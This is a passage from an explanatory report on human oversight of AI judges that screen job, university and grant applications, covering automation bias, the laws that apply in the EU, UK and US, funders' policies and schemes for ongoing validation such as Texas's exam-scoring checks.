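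Li and Agha, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, found that grant reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals carried information about quality that CVs and other measurements missed. But the way an institution presents AI advice can lead reviewers to use less of what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people in which showing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more and use less of what only they knew. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, AI explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Both findings can be true, because agreeing with a good AI judge more often raises average accuracy even if reviewers miss more of the exceptions.

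Recruiters can also reduce an AI's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for suitable people to contact about a vacancy. For jobs in which recruiters checked the AI's suggestions, its top suggestions included women at 71% of the rate for men. Among the suggested candidates whom recruiters contacted, the figure was 79%. Adding candidates whom the recruiters found themselves raised it to 85%, compared with 81% for jobs in which recruiters did not use the AI. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, so the difference between 85% and 81% may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. Higher rates for women also do not show that the recruiters found better candidates.

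These recruiters did more of their own work than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They viewed about 106 CVs per job on average and could search the whole database, while the participants could choose among only five candidates.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI judge may help more than having both do all of it. *AutoAnalysis* reports better results when the two handle different parts of a task, although this comparison is exploratory. In the Philippine experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, AI conducted the interviews and people made the decisions, and this arrangement succeeded despite professional recruiters' forecasts. For grants, Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) describes AI as clearly valuable for checking formal eligibility, such as deadlines and missing forms, but riskier for judging compliance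 and merit.

### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

Green surveyed 41 policies that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The condition therefore leaves the algorithms' flaws in place while making their use seem acceptable.
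4. Governments should therefore have to justify using an algorithm, and show that any human oversight works, before they adopt it.

He would also require democratic review and approval of these justifications. This requirement suits public funders and state universities better than private employers, but an employer can still test whether its reviewers catch errors.

The second premise is too broad if it means that oversight always fails, since the cases from Allegheny County and Jobindex are counterexamples. Walter (2023) proposes using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This accepts Green's demand for evidence without assuming what the evidence will show. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposed making tests of human oversight mandatory under the EU's AI Act. In earlier research by the same writers, people did not learn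 to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

A weak check can be better than none, as defenders of mandatory review can also argue, but that depends on what the institution would otherwise have done. Suppose an AI judge wrongly rejects 20 of a fellowship programme's 100 deserving applicants, and reviewers restore five of them. If the programme would have used the AI judge anyway, the review has helped five people. But suppose it would otherwise have kept its panel, which wrongly rejects ten, and switched only because the review made the AI judge seem safe. Then 15 deserving applicants lose out instead of ten. Green is concerned with this second situation, and an institution that never measures its reviewers' performance can't tell which one it is in.

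The reviewers may also take the blame when a decision causes harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

### Four ways to arrange the review

The cheapest arrangement shows the reviewer the AI judge's score along with the application. The likely problem is that the reviewer reads the application looking for reasons to agree with the score, or hardly reads it. If the AI judge is much better than the reviewer, this deference does little harm on average, but the review adds little except protection against gross errors.

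Institutions can instead have the reviewer record a score before seeing the AI judge's. This saves no reading time, and a reviewer who is allowed to revise the score may still move it towards the AI judge's. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error. But if the reviewer first moves halfway towards the AI judge's score, that score makes up three-quarters of the average, and the variance falls by only 37.5%. Institutions can avoid this by locking the reviewer's first score and combining the two scores by a fixed rule.

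A third arrangement calls in another person only when the human and AI scores differ by enough, as Virginia Tech does for essays. It fails when both make the same mistake. Suppose the AI judge would reject 20 of 100 deserving applicants and the first reader would reject 30. If their errors are independent, both would reject six of the same applicants, and no second person would read those applications. If both mark down clumsy prose, they could both reject as many as 20. The arrangement also depends on the first reader not knowing the AI judge's score. A reader who moved their own score halfway towards the AI's would turn a four-point gap into a two-point gap, which is too small to trigger another reading under Virginia Tech's rule.

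The last option is for people to review only the AI judge's rejections, like the checkers at "la Caixa". This gives a human reader to applications that would otherwise have none, but reviewers know that the AI judge rejected every application they open, and most will be weak. Suppose it rejects 800 applications, 20 of them deserving. Reviewers who recognise 70% of the deserving applications and mistakenly restore 10% of the others will restore 14 deserving applications and 78 undeserving ones. A panel that finds most of these disappointing may press the reviewers to restore fewer, and they could then miss some of the 14. Reviewers could judge more independently if the institution mixed in some applications that the AI judge had passed, without labelling which were which.

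### Reviewing cases and validating the system

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can correct a single output before it causes harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over time and retrain or redesign it if needed. Case review is real-time oversight, and ongoing human validation is systemic. Some faults appear only across many cases, so case review can miss them. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, every candidate the AI recommended was qualified, so a reviewer could check each recommendation carefully and find nothing wrong. Someone who counted the recommendations across many vacancies would have seen the bias.

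An institution can review each case without measuring its AI judge's accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose a fellowship programme's staff look at all 800 rejections with the AI judge's scores in view and agree with 790. The programme still doesn't know whether the AI judge was right or the staff simply followed it. Another programme might send out its 800 rejections automatically, then have people score a random 80 of those applications without seeing the AI judge's scores. It would learn roughly how often the AI judge rejects deserving applicants, but no person would have considered any of the 800 before they were rejected.

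## What laws and funders' rules allow

Many rules on automated selection rely on human review, although reviewers often fail to correct AI judges. In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets applicants rejected by an AI judge ask for a person to review the case. Under US law, whether the decision was discriminatory matters more than who or what made it. Some research funders are stricter than any of these laws and forbid their reviewers to use AI to assess proposals.

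### When EU law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

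Employers would usually have to rely on the contract exception, because consent must be freely given and people who have to accept automated scoring to apply have little choice. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to remove irrelevant ones automatically. An employer with 1,000 applications would have a weaker case, as would one whose AI judge was choosing between adequate candidates.

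In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as making an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that SCHUFA had made an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would not have applied to the agency, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

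The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores to employers. It also makes how often people overrule an AI judge useful evidence, although the court did not set a threshold. The checkers at "la Caixa" restored 38% of the proposals that the AI flagged, so it would be hard to argue that the flags decided those cases. If reviewers confirmed 790 of 800 rejections, a court might more easily conclude that the scores had decided them, although the reviewers could have had good reasons to agree.

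A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much different data would have changed the result. An institution could do this by changing one fact in an application and having its AI judge score it again.

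### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would allow organisations to make solely automated decisions, but only in the same three cases that are now exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

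A less prominent change in the Commission's proposal may matter more to applicants. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a rejected applicant could no longer argue that the employer should have used a panel.

Member states have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, also kept the wording about a right. But its preamble still stated that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could make. It added that an organisation choosing among equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive, which would not require it to compare them with a human panel.

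The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Until both sides adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

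### The UK's looser rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 in February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the ICO's guidance explains what counts as meaningful. Most organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to take such decisions, so an AI-only rejection could be lawful in the UK but unlawful in the EU. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

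The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. If an AI-only decision relies even partly on such data, the organisation must have the person's explicit consent or meet narrow public-interest conditions. This is a problem for AI judges that read free text, because an applicant who explains a gap in employment by mentioning depression has given the AI judge health data. The employer could tell the AI judge to ignore it, but would struggle to prove that it had, since a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision.

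The right to human intervention is also a weak protection against false rejections, because applicants have to ask for it. Suppose an AI judge rejects 800 people, 20 of whom deserved to go forward, and 5% of the 800 ask for a review. If deserving applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, a person would reconsider only about one of the 20.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates, and systems that decide who gets into schools, universities or vocational training. The Act exempts systems that only do minor tasks, such as preparing files for a human assessor, unless they profile people, for example by predicting their performance at work. Most AI judges in hiring and admissions would therefore count as high-risk.

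Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override them and stop them. An institution that uses one has several duties of its own:

- It must put people with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of oversight.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier if it seems to pose a risk to people's rights.
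- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- If it is a public body, such as a state university, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

Applicants who believe a decision harmed their rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

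None of these duties requires a person to consider each application. An employer could meet the oversight duty by having trained staff monitor the system's results and stop it if necessary, but still break Article 22 by rejecting people automatically. If a recruiter properly considered every case, Article 22 would not apply, but the AI Act's duties still would.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and admissions. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment, so an AI interviewer in the EU may not score a candidate's enthusiasm from tone of voice.

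The Act's high-risk list does not include research grants. It covers public benefits and services, but only essential ones such as healthcare and social security. An AI judge that scores project proposals therefore falls outside the high-risk rules. The rules might cover an AI judge that scores applicants for a doctoral fellowship if the result also decides who gets a university place or a job.

### Mobley v. Workday

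US federal law has no equivalent of Article 22, so applicants who object to an AI judge usually have to show discrimination, though not always that it was intentional. Under disparate impact law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases lower priority, but applicants can still sue.

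In 2023 Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

Workday was not the employer in these cases, so Mobley needed another basis for holding it liable. He argued that employers had delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to Workday, which made it their agent under discrimination law. Judge Rita Lin has ruled several times on whether the case can proceed, but no court has found that the software discriminated.

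| Date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it was the employers' agent | Mobley may try to prove that Workday was an agent |
| May 2025 | Lin gave preliminary approval to a group claim for age discrimination | Other applicants could join, and more than 15,000 have |
| June 2026 | Lin allowed claims under California law and a disability claim, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds | The remaining claims continue |
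| September 2026 | The plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants | Lin has not ruled |
| November 2026 | Workday opposed the wider classes and asked Lin to break up the age group | A hearing on both is set for 9 March 2027 |

The disability claim is that Workday's software identifies disabled applicants from signs such as gaps in employment. This would be a problem even if the software never uses disability itself as a factor, as Workday says.

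Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's latest argument, that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" being challenged. Three features are in dispute. One compares CVs with job adverts, one measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Because each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up, Workday says a court would have to examine each job separately to see whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

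This is a serious objection to a group claim, because how much an AI judge decides varies between employers. But the objection doesn't show that people made the decisions at any particular employer. If Lin breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, though few are likely to think suing over one lost job is worth the cost.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. Applicants cannot see whether they were scored, so the evidence would have to come from records that Workday and the employers hold. Workday adds that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and nearly 500 that did not. That similarity is weak evidence about discrimination, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful test would compare how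 often older and younger applicants were rejected with and without the features. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case did not include it.

Sellers reports that court filings in the case count about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's tools. Recruiters also use those tools to record their own decisions, so this is not a count of people whom AI rejected. Bot Mutiny found no such count in Workday's November filings.

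A win for Mobley would make the supplier liable as well as the employer. The plaintiffs in another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, don't need to prove discrimination. They allege that Eightfold's software profiled and scored applicants without telling them enough, which they say raises issues under consumer-report laws (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Those laws let people see and correct reports about them, so a win could give applicants access to their scores.

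Federal law also limits how employers can correct adverse impact. Since 1991 it has barred them from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin. In the earlier example with two groups of 100 applicants, if the groups differed by one of these traits, a US employer could not raise group B's scores to equalise the selection rates. It could look for another selection method that predicts performance equally well and has less adverse impact.

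### State and city rules

Several US states and New York City have added rules of their own.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit and notice to candidates |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions; notice that the employer uses AI |
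| California | Discrimination rules in force since October 2025; privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 | Discrimination law covers automated systems; notice, access to information and a limited right to opt out |
| Colorado | New law signed in May 2026 | Replaces a 2024 act before its main duties took effect |
| Connecticut | Partly in force since October 2026; fuller notice duties from October 2027 | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim |

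New York City's law requires an audit, but an employer can still use a tool that does badly in it. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleges. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An AI-only rejection clearly falls within these rules, but an employer can avoid them by stating that its recruiters give the score no more weight than any other criterion.

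Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" because the city had misdirected complaints and checked published audits only superficially. The city had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, but fines will not deter employers who don't expect to be caught.

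Connecticut's definition is broader than New York's. It covers scores, rankings and recommendations that meaningfully alter an employment decision, even if other evidence counts for more. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Connecticut's ban on blaming AI applies only to discrimination claims, but it resembles Judge McMahon's response to the government in the humanities grants case.

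California's new privacy rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, a business needs someone who can interpret the AI's output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Applicants can opt out of automated hiring decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business can also refuse an opt-out if it uses the AI judge only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the judge works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Many employers would claim this second exception, and they would need test results to support it.

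An older Illinois law applies when an employer relies solely on AI analysis of recorded video interviews to choose whom to interview in person. The employer must collect and report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it selects and rejects, so the state can look for adverse impact without waiting for an applicant to sue. Similar records on age could have helped settle part of the dispute in Mobley's case.

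### What funders allow reviewers to do

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across the EU and associated countries, bases its policy on confidentiality and "non-delegation", meaning that reviewers must evaluate proposals themselves. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), which the ERC issued for panel members and outside reviewers, applies these principles to particular uses.

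| Use of AI by a reviewer | Does the ERC allow it? |
|---|---|
| Summarising a proposal to avoid reading it in full | No, even on the reviewer's own computer |
| Judging how novel the proposal is | No, even if the tool keeps the text private |
| Drafting a review for the reviewer to edit | No |
| Checking a review for missing points | No |
| Turning the reviewer's own notes into paragraphs | Only with a secure tool, and without adding new judgements |
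| Improving the language of a review | Yes, without sharing personal data or the proposal |
| Searching for information on the topic | Yes, without entering the proposal's text |

Since June 2023, NIH has barred reviewers from uploading applications or critiques to online generative AI tools, mainly to protect confidentiality, because it cannot control what happens to the text. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) introduced a similar ban in 2023, and UKRI told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments.

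A funder can solve the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own secure computers, but that does not answer the ERC's other objection. Good evidence supports some of the ERC's restrictions. People who see an AI's answer tend to move towards it, so a reviewer who edits an AI draft may keep judgements they would not have made themselves.

The ERC's ban on using AI to check for missing points is harder to defend. A reviewer who has already recorded a score could ask a secure model what they had overlooked, then check its suggestions against the proposal. The ERC is right that deciding what matters is part of the evaluation, which is its reason for the ban, but reviewers could still decide which suggestions mattered. Comparing their original and final scores would show whether the AI had changed their minds. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that such help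 could improve the judgements of reviewers who assess proposals better than the AI does.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, allows a use of AI closer to what the ERC forbids. In May 2026 it announced that secure language models would help with the initial review of proposals for IGoR, its programme on AI for biomedical research. The models organise and summarise applicants' first submissions of five to ten pages, and ARPA-H says that human experts remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions. Griffin (2026), in *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, advises applicants to use clear headings and state their main claims explicitly, because he expects reviewers to see the AI summary first. If he is right, a badly summarised proposal starts at a disadvantage even though no AI has scored it. ARPA-H could reduce this risk by having reviewers read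 the submissions before the summaries.

Most of these bans cover individual reviewers and do not clearly stop an organiser from running its own AI judge before any reviewer is involved, as CRANE did in a UKRI-funded call. UKRI's promise to keep expert judgement at the heart of every decision is broader, but it does not explicitly bar an AI judge from rejecting a proposal before a person has considered it.

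### One AI-only rejection in each field

Suppose an AI judge gives an application 11 points when the pass mark is 12, and the institution sends a rejection before anyone has read the application. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies | Lawful with the required safeguards, unless the AI judge relies on sensitive data | Lawful unless discriminatory; some states and cities add duties |
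| University place | Same test, but national law matters more for public universities | Same as for a job | Lawful unless discriminatory, but adverse impact is harder to challenge |
| Research grant | Same test if the rejection significantly affects the researcher | Same safeguards if the rejection significantly affects the researcher | Depends mainly on the funder |

In the EU, an employer would have to explain why filling a job required rejecting an applicant automatically. If there were 1,000 applications, a person spending three minutes on each could consider them all in 50 hours. That makes it hard to call automation necessary under current law, though this argument might no longer hold if the European Commission's proposal passes.

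In some EU countries, public universities admit students under public law, so they may not be able to use the contract exception. They would then need a national law that authorises automated admissions and protects applicants. In the US, a student who suspects racial bias is in a weaker position than a job applicant, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintentional disparate impact under Title VI, the main law against racial discrimination by federally funded institutions. The student would need evidence that the university discriminated intentionally, which is difficult to find in an AI judge's score.

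For a grant, whether the European and UK rules apply depends on how much the rejection affects the researcher. Losing a £10,000 pilot project may not be enough. An early-career researcher could make a stronger case by citing the Dutch evidence that people who narrowly miss a grant go on to win much less funding. Data protection law protects people, not universities, so the claim would also be stronger if the AI judge had assessed the researcher's record as well as the project.

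A funder's own rules may give applicants more protection. An ERC reviewer who let AI reject a proposal would break the non-delegation rule even if the grant was small. NIH has less freedom than most funders, because US law requires expert peer review of its grant applications. ARPA-H usually funds research through agreements outside the standard grant rules, so its applicants depend more on the agency's own promise that people will make the decisions.

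## What ongoing human validation would consist of

Ongoing human validation means repeatedly checking an AI judge in use against new human judgements and later outcomes, with the power to change or stop it. Even where the law lets an AI judge decide alone, the institution needs to know whether its decisions are good, and their quality can change from one round to the next.

### Why one validation goes out of date

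The argument for repeating the checks runs as follows:

1. A validation shows how well one version of an AI judge, with one set of instructions, scored one set of applications.
2. The model, the instructions and the applications all change over time.
3. Such changes can increase false rejections without anyone noticing, because nobody reads the rejected applications.
4. An institution that relies on an AI judge therefore has to keep validating it.

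Suppliers often replace the model behind a product. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, later models did not show GPT-3.5's preference for White names, so an upgrade alone could change who gets an interview. Applicant pools change too. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), warns that a funder might develop a model for biomedical proposals and later use it on social science. Institutions also revise their criteria, and applicants learn what an AI judge rewards.

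An institution could avoid the first problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers and never updating it. But the applicants would still change, as in the earlier example of cover letters matched to job adverts, where the same judge began to pass mostly unsuitable people. A model that never changes also gives applicants more time to work out what scores well.

A good scheme would also test the human panel, since hardly anyone revalidates those. But an AI judge can change more suddenly, because a model update can alter every score at once, while panels usually replace a few members at a time.

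Little is known about how much AI judges drift in practice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of AI judges that assess the output of other AI systems in healthcare. None tested whether scores stayed stable over time, so the review cannot show whether drift is large. Most of the research teams had no period of use to study, because only one study described a judge in full use. Thirteen studies involved no human validators.

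### How Texas checks its exam-scoring engine

School exams are a well-documented example, because some US states already have people re-score some of the answers a machine has marked. Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in STAAR, its state exams. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state began by collecting 3,000 answers that people had already scored in two rounds. State officials stress that the engine is not a generative AI tool like ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

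In spring 2024 the engine scored all 9.7 million answers in the reading and writing exams, and people also scored 28% of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes three reasons for sending an answer to a person:

- The computer picked it at random, as it did for about 10% of answers.
- The answer was unusual, for example because it contained few of the words in the engine's training data.
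- The engine's score had a low confidence value, which estimates how likely the score is to match a person's.

The human readers did not see the engine's score, and their score became the final one. A second person re-read a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays that went to people. Staff reviewed the results every day. Shortly after the exams closed, the supplier refitted the engine to human scores from the random sample of that year's students, then re-scored every answer with the new version to produce the final scores.

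The state used limits to identify questions that the engine scored badly. For short answers, the engine's rate of matching a person's score could be at most 5.25 percentage points lower than the rate at which two people matched each other. Its weighted kappa could be at most 0.10 lower than theirs, and its average score could differ from people's by at most 0.15 standard deviations. For essays, weighted kappa had to be at least 0.7. The table gives the average results for short answers.

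| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people gave the same score | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| The engine matched the final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Weighted kappa between two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa between the engine and people | 0.86 | 0.61 |

In the random sample, every question stayed within the limits. When the supplier checked seven groups of students separately, one short-answer question missed a limit for boys and for students still learning English. The low-confidence answers were harder for both people and the engine to score, but the engine's agreement fell much further than people's, so the confidence values helped find answers that needed a human reader.

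The engine's results look slightly better than they should. An expert had settled the final human score wherever two readers disagreed, which makes that score easier to match than a single reader's. The supplier had also fitted the engine on about a quarter of the sampled short answers. In a separate test, the supplier used mostly answers on which two readers had agreed, and acknowledged that this made human agreement look falsely high. An institution that tests its AI judge only on clear cases would make the same mistake.

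The random check also excluded the roughly 10% of essays that received an automatic zero, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or because the student had copied the exam text. Most of these zeros were probably right, but no person read the essays to confirm it. A selection programme should therefore also sample the applications that its fixed rules remove, such as the 1,800 that never reached the AI judge at Purdue.

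### A scheme for a fellowship programme

The fellowship programme with 1,000 applications for 50 places could adapt these methods in eight steps:

1. Write down what makes an application deserving.
2. Train a reference panel to apply this standard.
3. Have the panel score a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the AI judge's scores.
4. Add more applications from near the cut-off and from small groups of applicants.
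5. Re-run a fixed set of test applications whenever the model or its instructions change.
6. Compare the AI judge's scores and the panel's with later outcomes.
7. Look for patterns in appeals.
8. Investigate, re-score or stop when a result passes a limit that the programme set in advance.

The written standard should describe the qualities the programme is meant to select for, even if other qualities are easier to score consistently. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on almost every score, but the scores would be a poor measure of how well anyone writes.

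The standard will also need revising, because real applications never fit it exactly. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that experts in Texas raised the marks of about 27,200 students in 2026 after reviewing short typed answers, which the automated engine does not score. A spokesperson said the experts might, for example, accept "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". Similarly, a fellowship programme might find that its rule on "research experience" leaves out people who did research in a company. The programme should record the date of each change and re-score its test applications under the new wording, or it will mistake the change for drift.

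A reference panel is a group of people whose scores the programme uses to test the AI judge. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains how Texas trains its readers. Teachers first agree on scores for real answers that clearly illustrate each mark, and discuss the reasons. Readers study these answers, practise on others and must then pass a qualifying test before they can score the exam.

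The fellowship programme could do the same with past applications. It should also choose readers with different backgrounds, because careful training would not have helped St George's if every reader had shared the selectors' prejudices.

### Reading applications that the AI judge rejected

In blind re-scoring, people score applications without seeing the AI judge's scores. At the fellowship programme, two panel members would separately score each sampled application, without knowing whether the AI judge had passed it. If they do this before the programme sends its decisions, the programme can still put forward any deserving applicant the AI judge had not passed.

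The random sample shows how the judge performs overall. But most applications are far from the cut-off, so the programme also needs extra readings close to it, where mistakes are more likely. It then has to weight the results, because it has read a larger share of some groups than others. Suppose the AI judge rejects 800 applications, 100 of them just below the cut-off. The panel reads half of those 100 and finds six deserving ones, then reads one in ten of the other 700 and finds one. Each application read in the first group represents two, and each one read in the second represents ten, so the estimate is 6 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 22 deserving rejections. If the programme treated the 120 readings as a simple random sample, it would estimate 47.

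Small groups need extra readings because a sample may include too few of their members. If 30 of the 800 rejected applicants were non-native speakers of English, a 10% sample would include about three of them. The panel could read all 30 applications instead.

Human spot-checks can also help choose between AI judges. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that AI models compete to allocate money while human jurors judge a small share of the questions. Deep Funding, a scheme that supports open-source software, uses this idea. Jurors compare pairs of projects and decide which contributed more to other software, and the models that best match the jurors have the most influence on who gets paid. If developers cannot predict which pairs the jurors will see, their models have to do well on every pair.

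A funder could use a similar contest to choose an AI judge for grant proposals. But the contest rewards models for copying the jurors, including any prejudice the jurors share. Mistakes also matter more in selection, because an applicant whom a model slightly undervalues can fall just below the cut-off and get nothing. A software project undervalued by the same amount would still get most of its money.

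### Test applications that stay the same

The fixed test applications let the programme compare an AI judge with its earlier versions. Most should be past applications with agreed panel scores. Others should be altered copies with a planted flaw, a different dialect or AI-polished prose, to show whether a known weakness has got better or worse. The programme should keep the set secret from applicants and the supplier. It should have the AI judge score each application several times, since some judges give a different score the second time. It should also repeat the test regularly in case the supplier changes the model without saying so.

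After each update to the AI judge, the programme should count how many test applications cross the cut-off in either direction, and have the panel read those again. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a new version could move 15 of 200 applications below the cut-off and 15 others above it, and leave the average unchanged.

The panel's scoring can drift too, so its members should re-score a few old applications in each round without seeing the earlier scores. Comparing these results with those for new applications helps show what has changed.

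| What has changed | Old test applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | The AI judge's scores change | Agreement with the panel may change |
| The applicants or their writing tools | Neither judge's scores change | Agreement probably falls |
| The panel's standards | The panel's scores change | Agreement probably falls |

The programme also needs records that link each result to a version of the judge. *LLJ Cards*, the guide by Chehbouni and colleagues, offers a template with 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover, among other things, the model version, the date of access, the prompt structure and whether anyone tested the judge's validity and reliability. Only one covers plans for maintaining or retiring the system. A completed template is therefore a good record of how an institution set up its judge, but the institution would need to add the results of each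 later check.

### Learning from outcomes and appeals

Later outcomes can show whether the AI judge or the panel was right when they disagreed. The most useful cases are applicants whom the AI judge rejected and the panel put forward, because without the panel the programme would never have seen how they did. But outcomes arrive too slowly to give early warning, especially for research funders.

Funders can learn faster by testing an AI judge in the background while people make the decisions. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that in the "la Caixa" Foundation's pilot of its triage system, one of the 86 proposals the process rejected, which they describe as unusual, went on to win funding. They call this result highly accurate, but the foundation funds only about one proposal in 20, so 86 chosen at random would have included about four winners. The triage probably did better than chance,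 but one pilot of this size is weak evidence of how much better.

Now that the system is live, specialists no longer see the proposals it rejects. The foundation could keep learning by sending a few of them for full review each year. *Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026) describes an ongoing UKRI-led background test of a related question. Agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, but their predictions do not affect decisions on the proposals.

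Appeals are easier to collect than outcomes but harder to interpret. In 2025, schools and parents asked Texas to re-score about 21,600 reading tests, and people raised the scores of 28% of them (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). In 2026, requests roughly tripled to 64,489, but the number of raised scores only doubled, to more than 13,300 (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). This lower success rate does not show that the scoring engine improved, because the additional tests may have been less likely to gain points.

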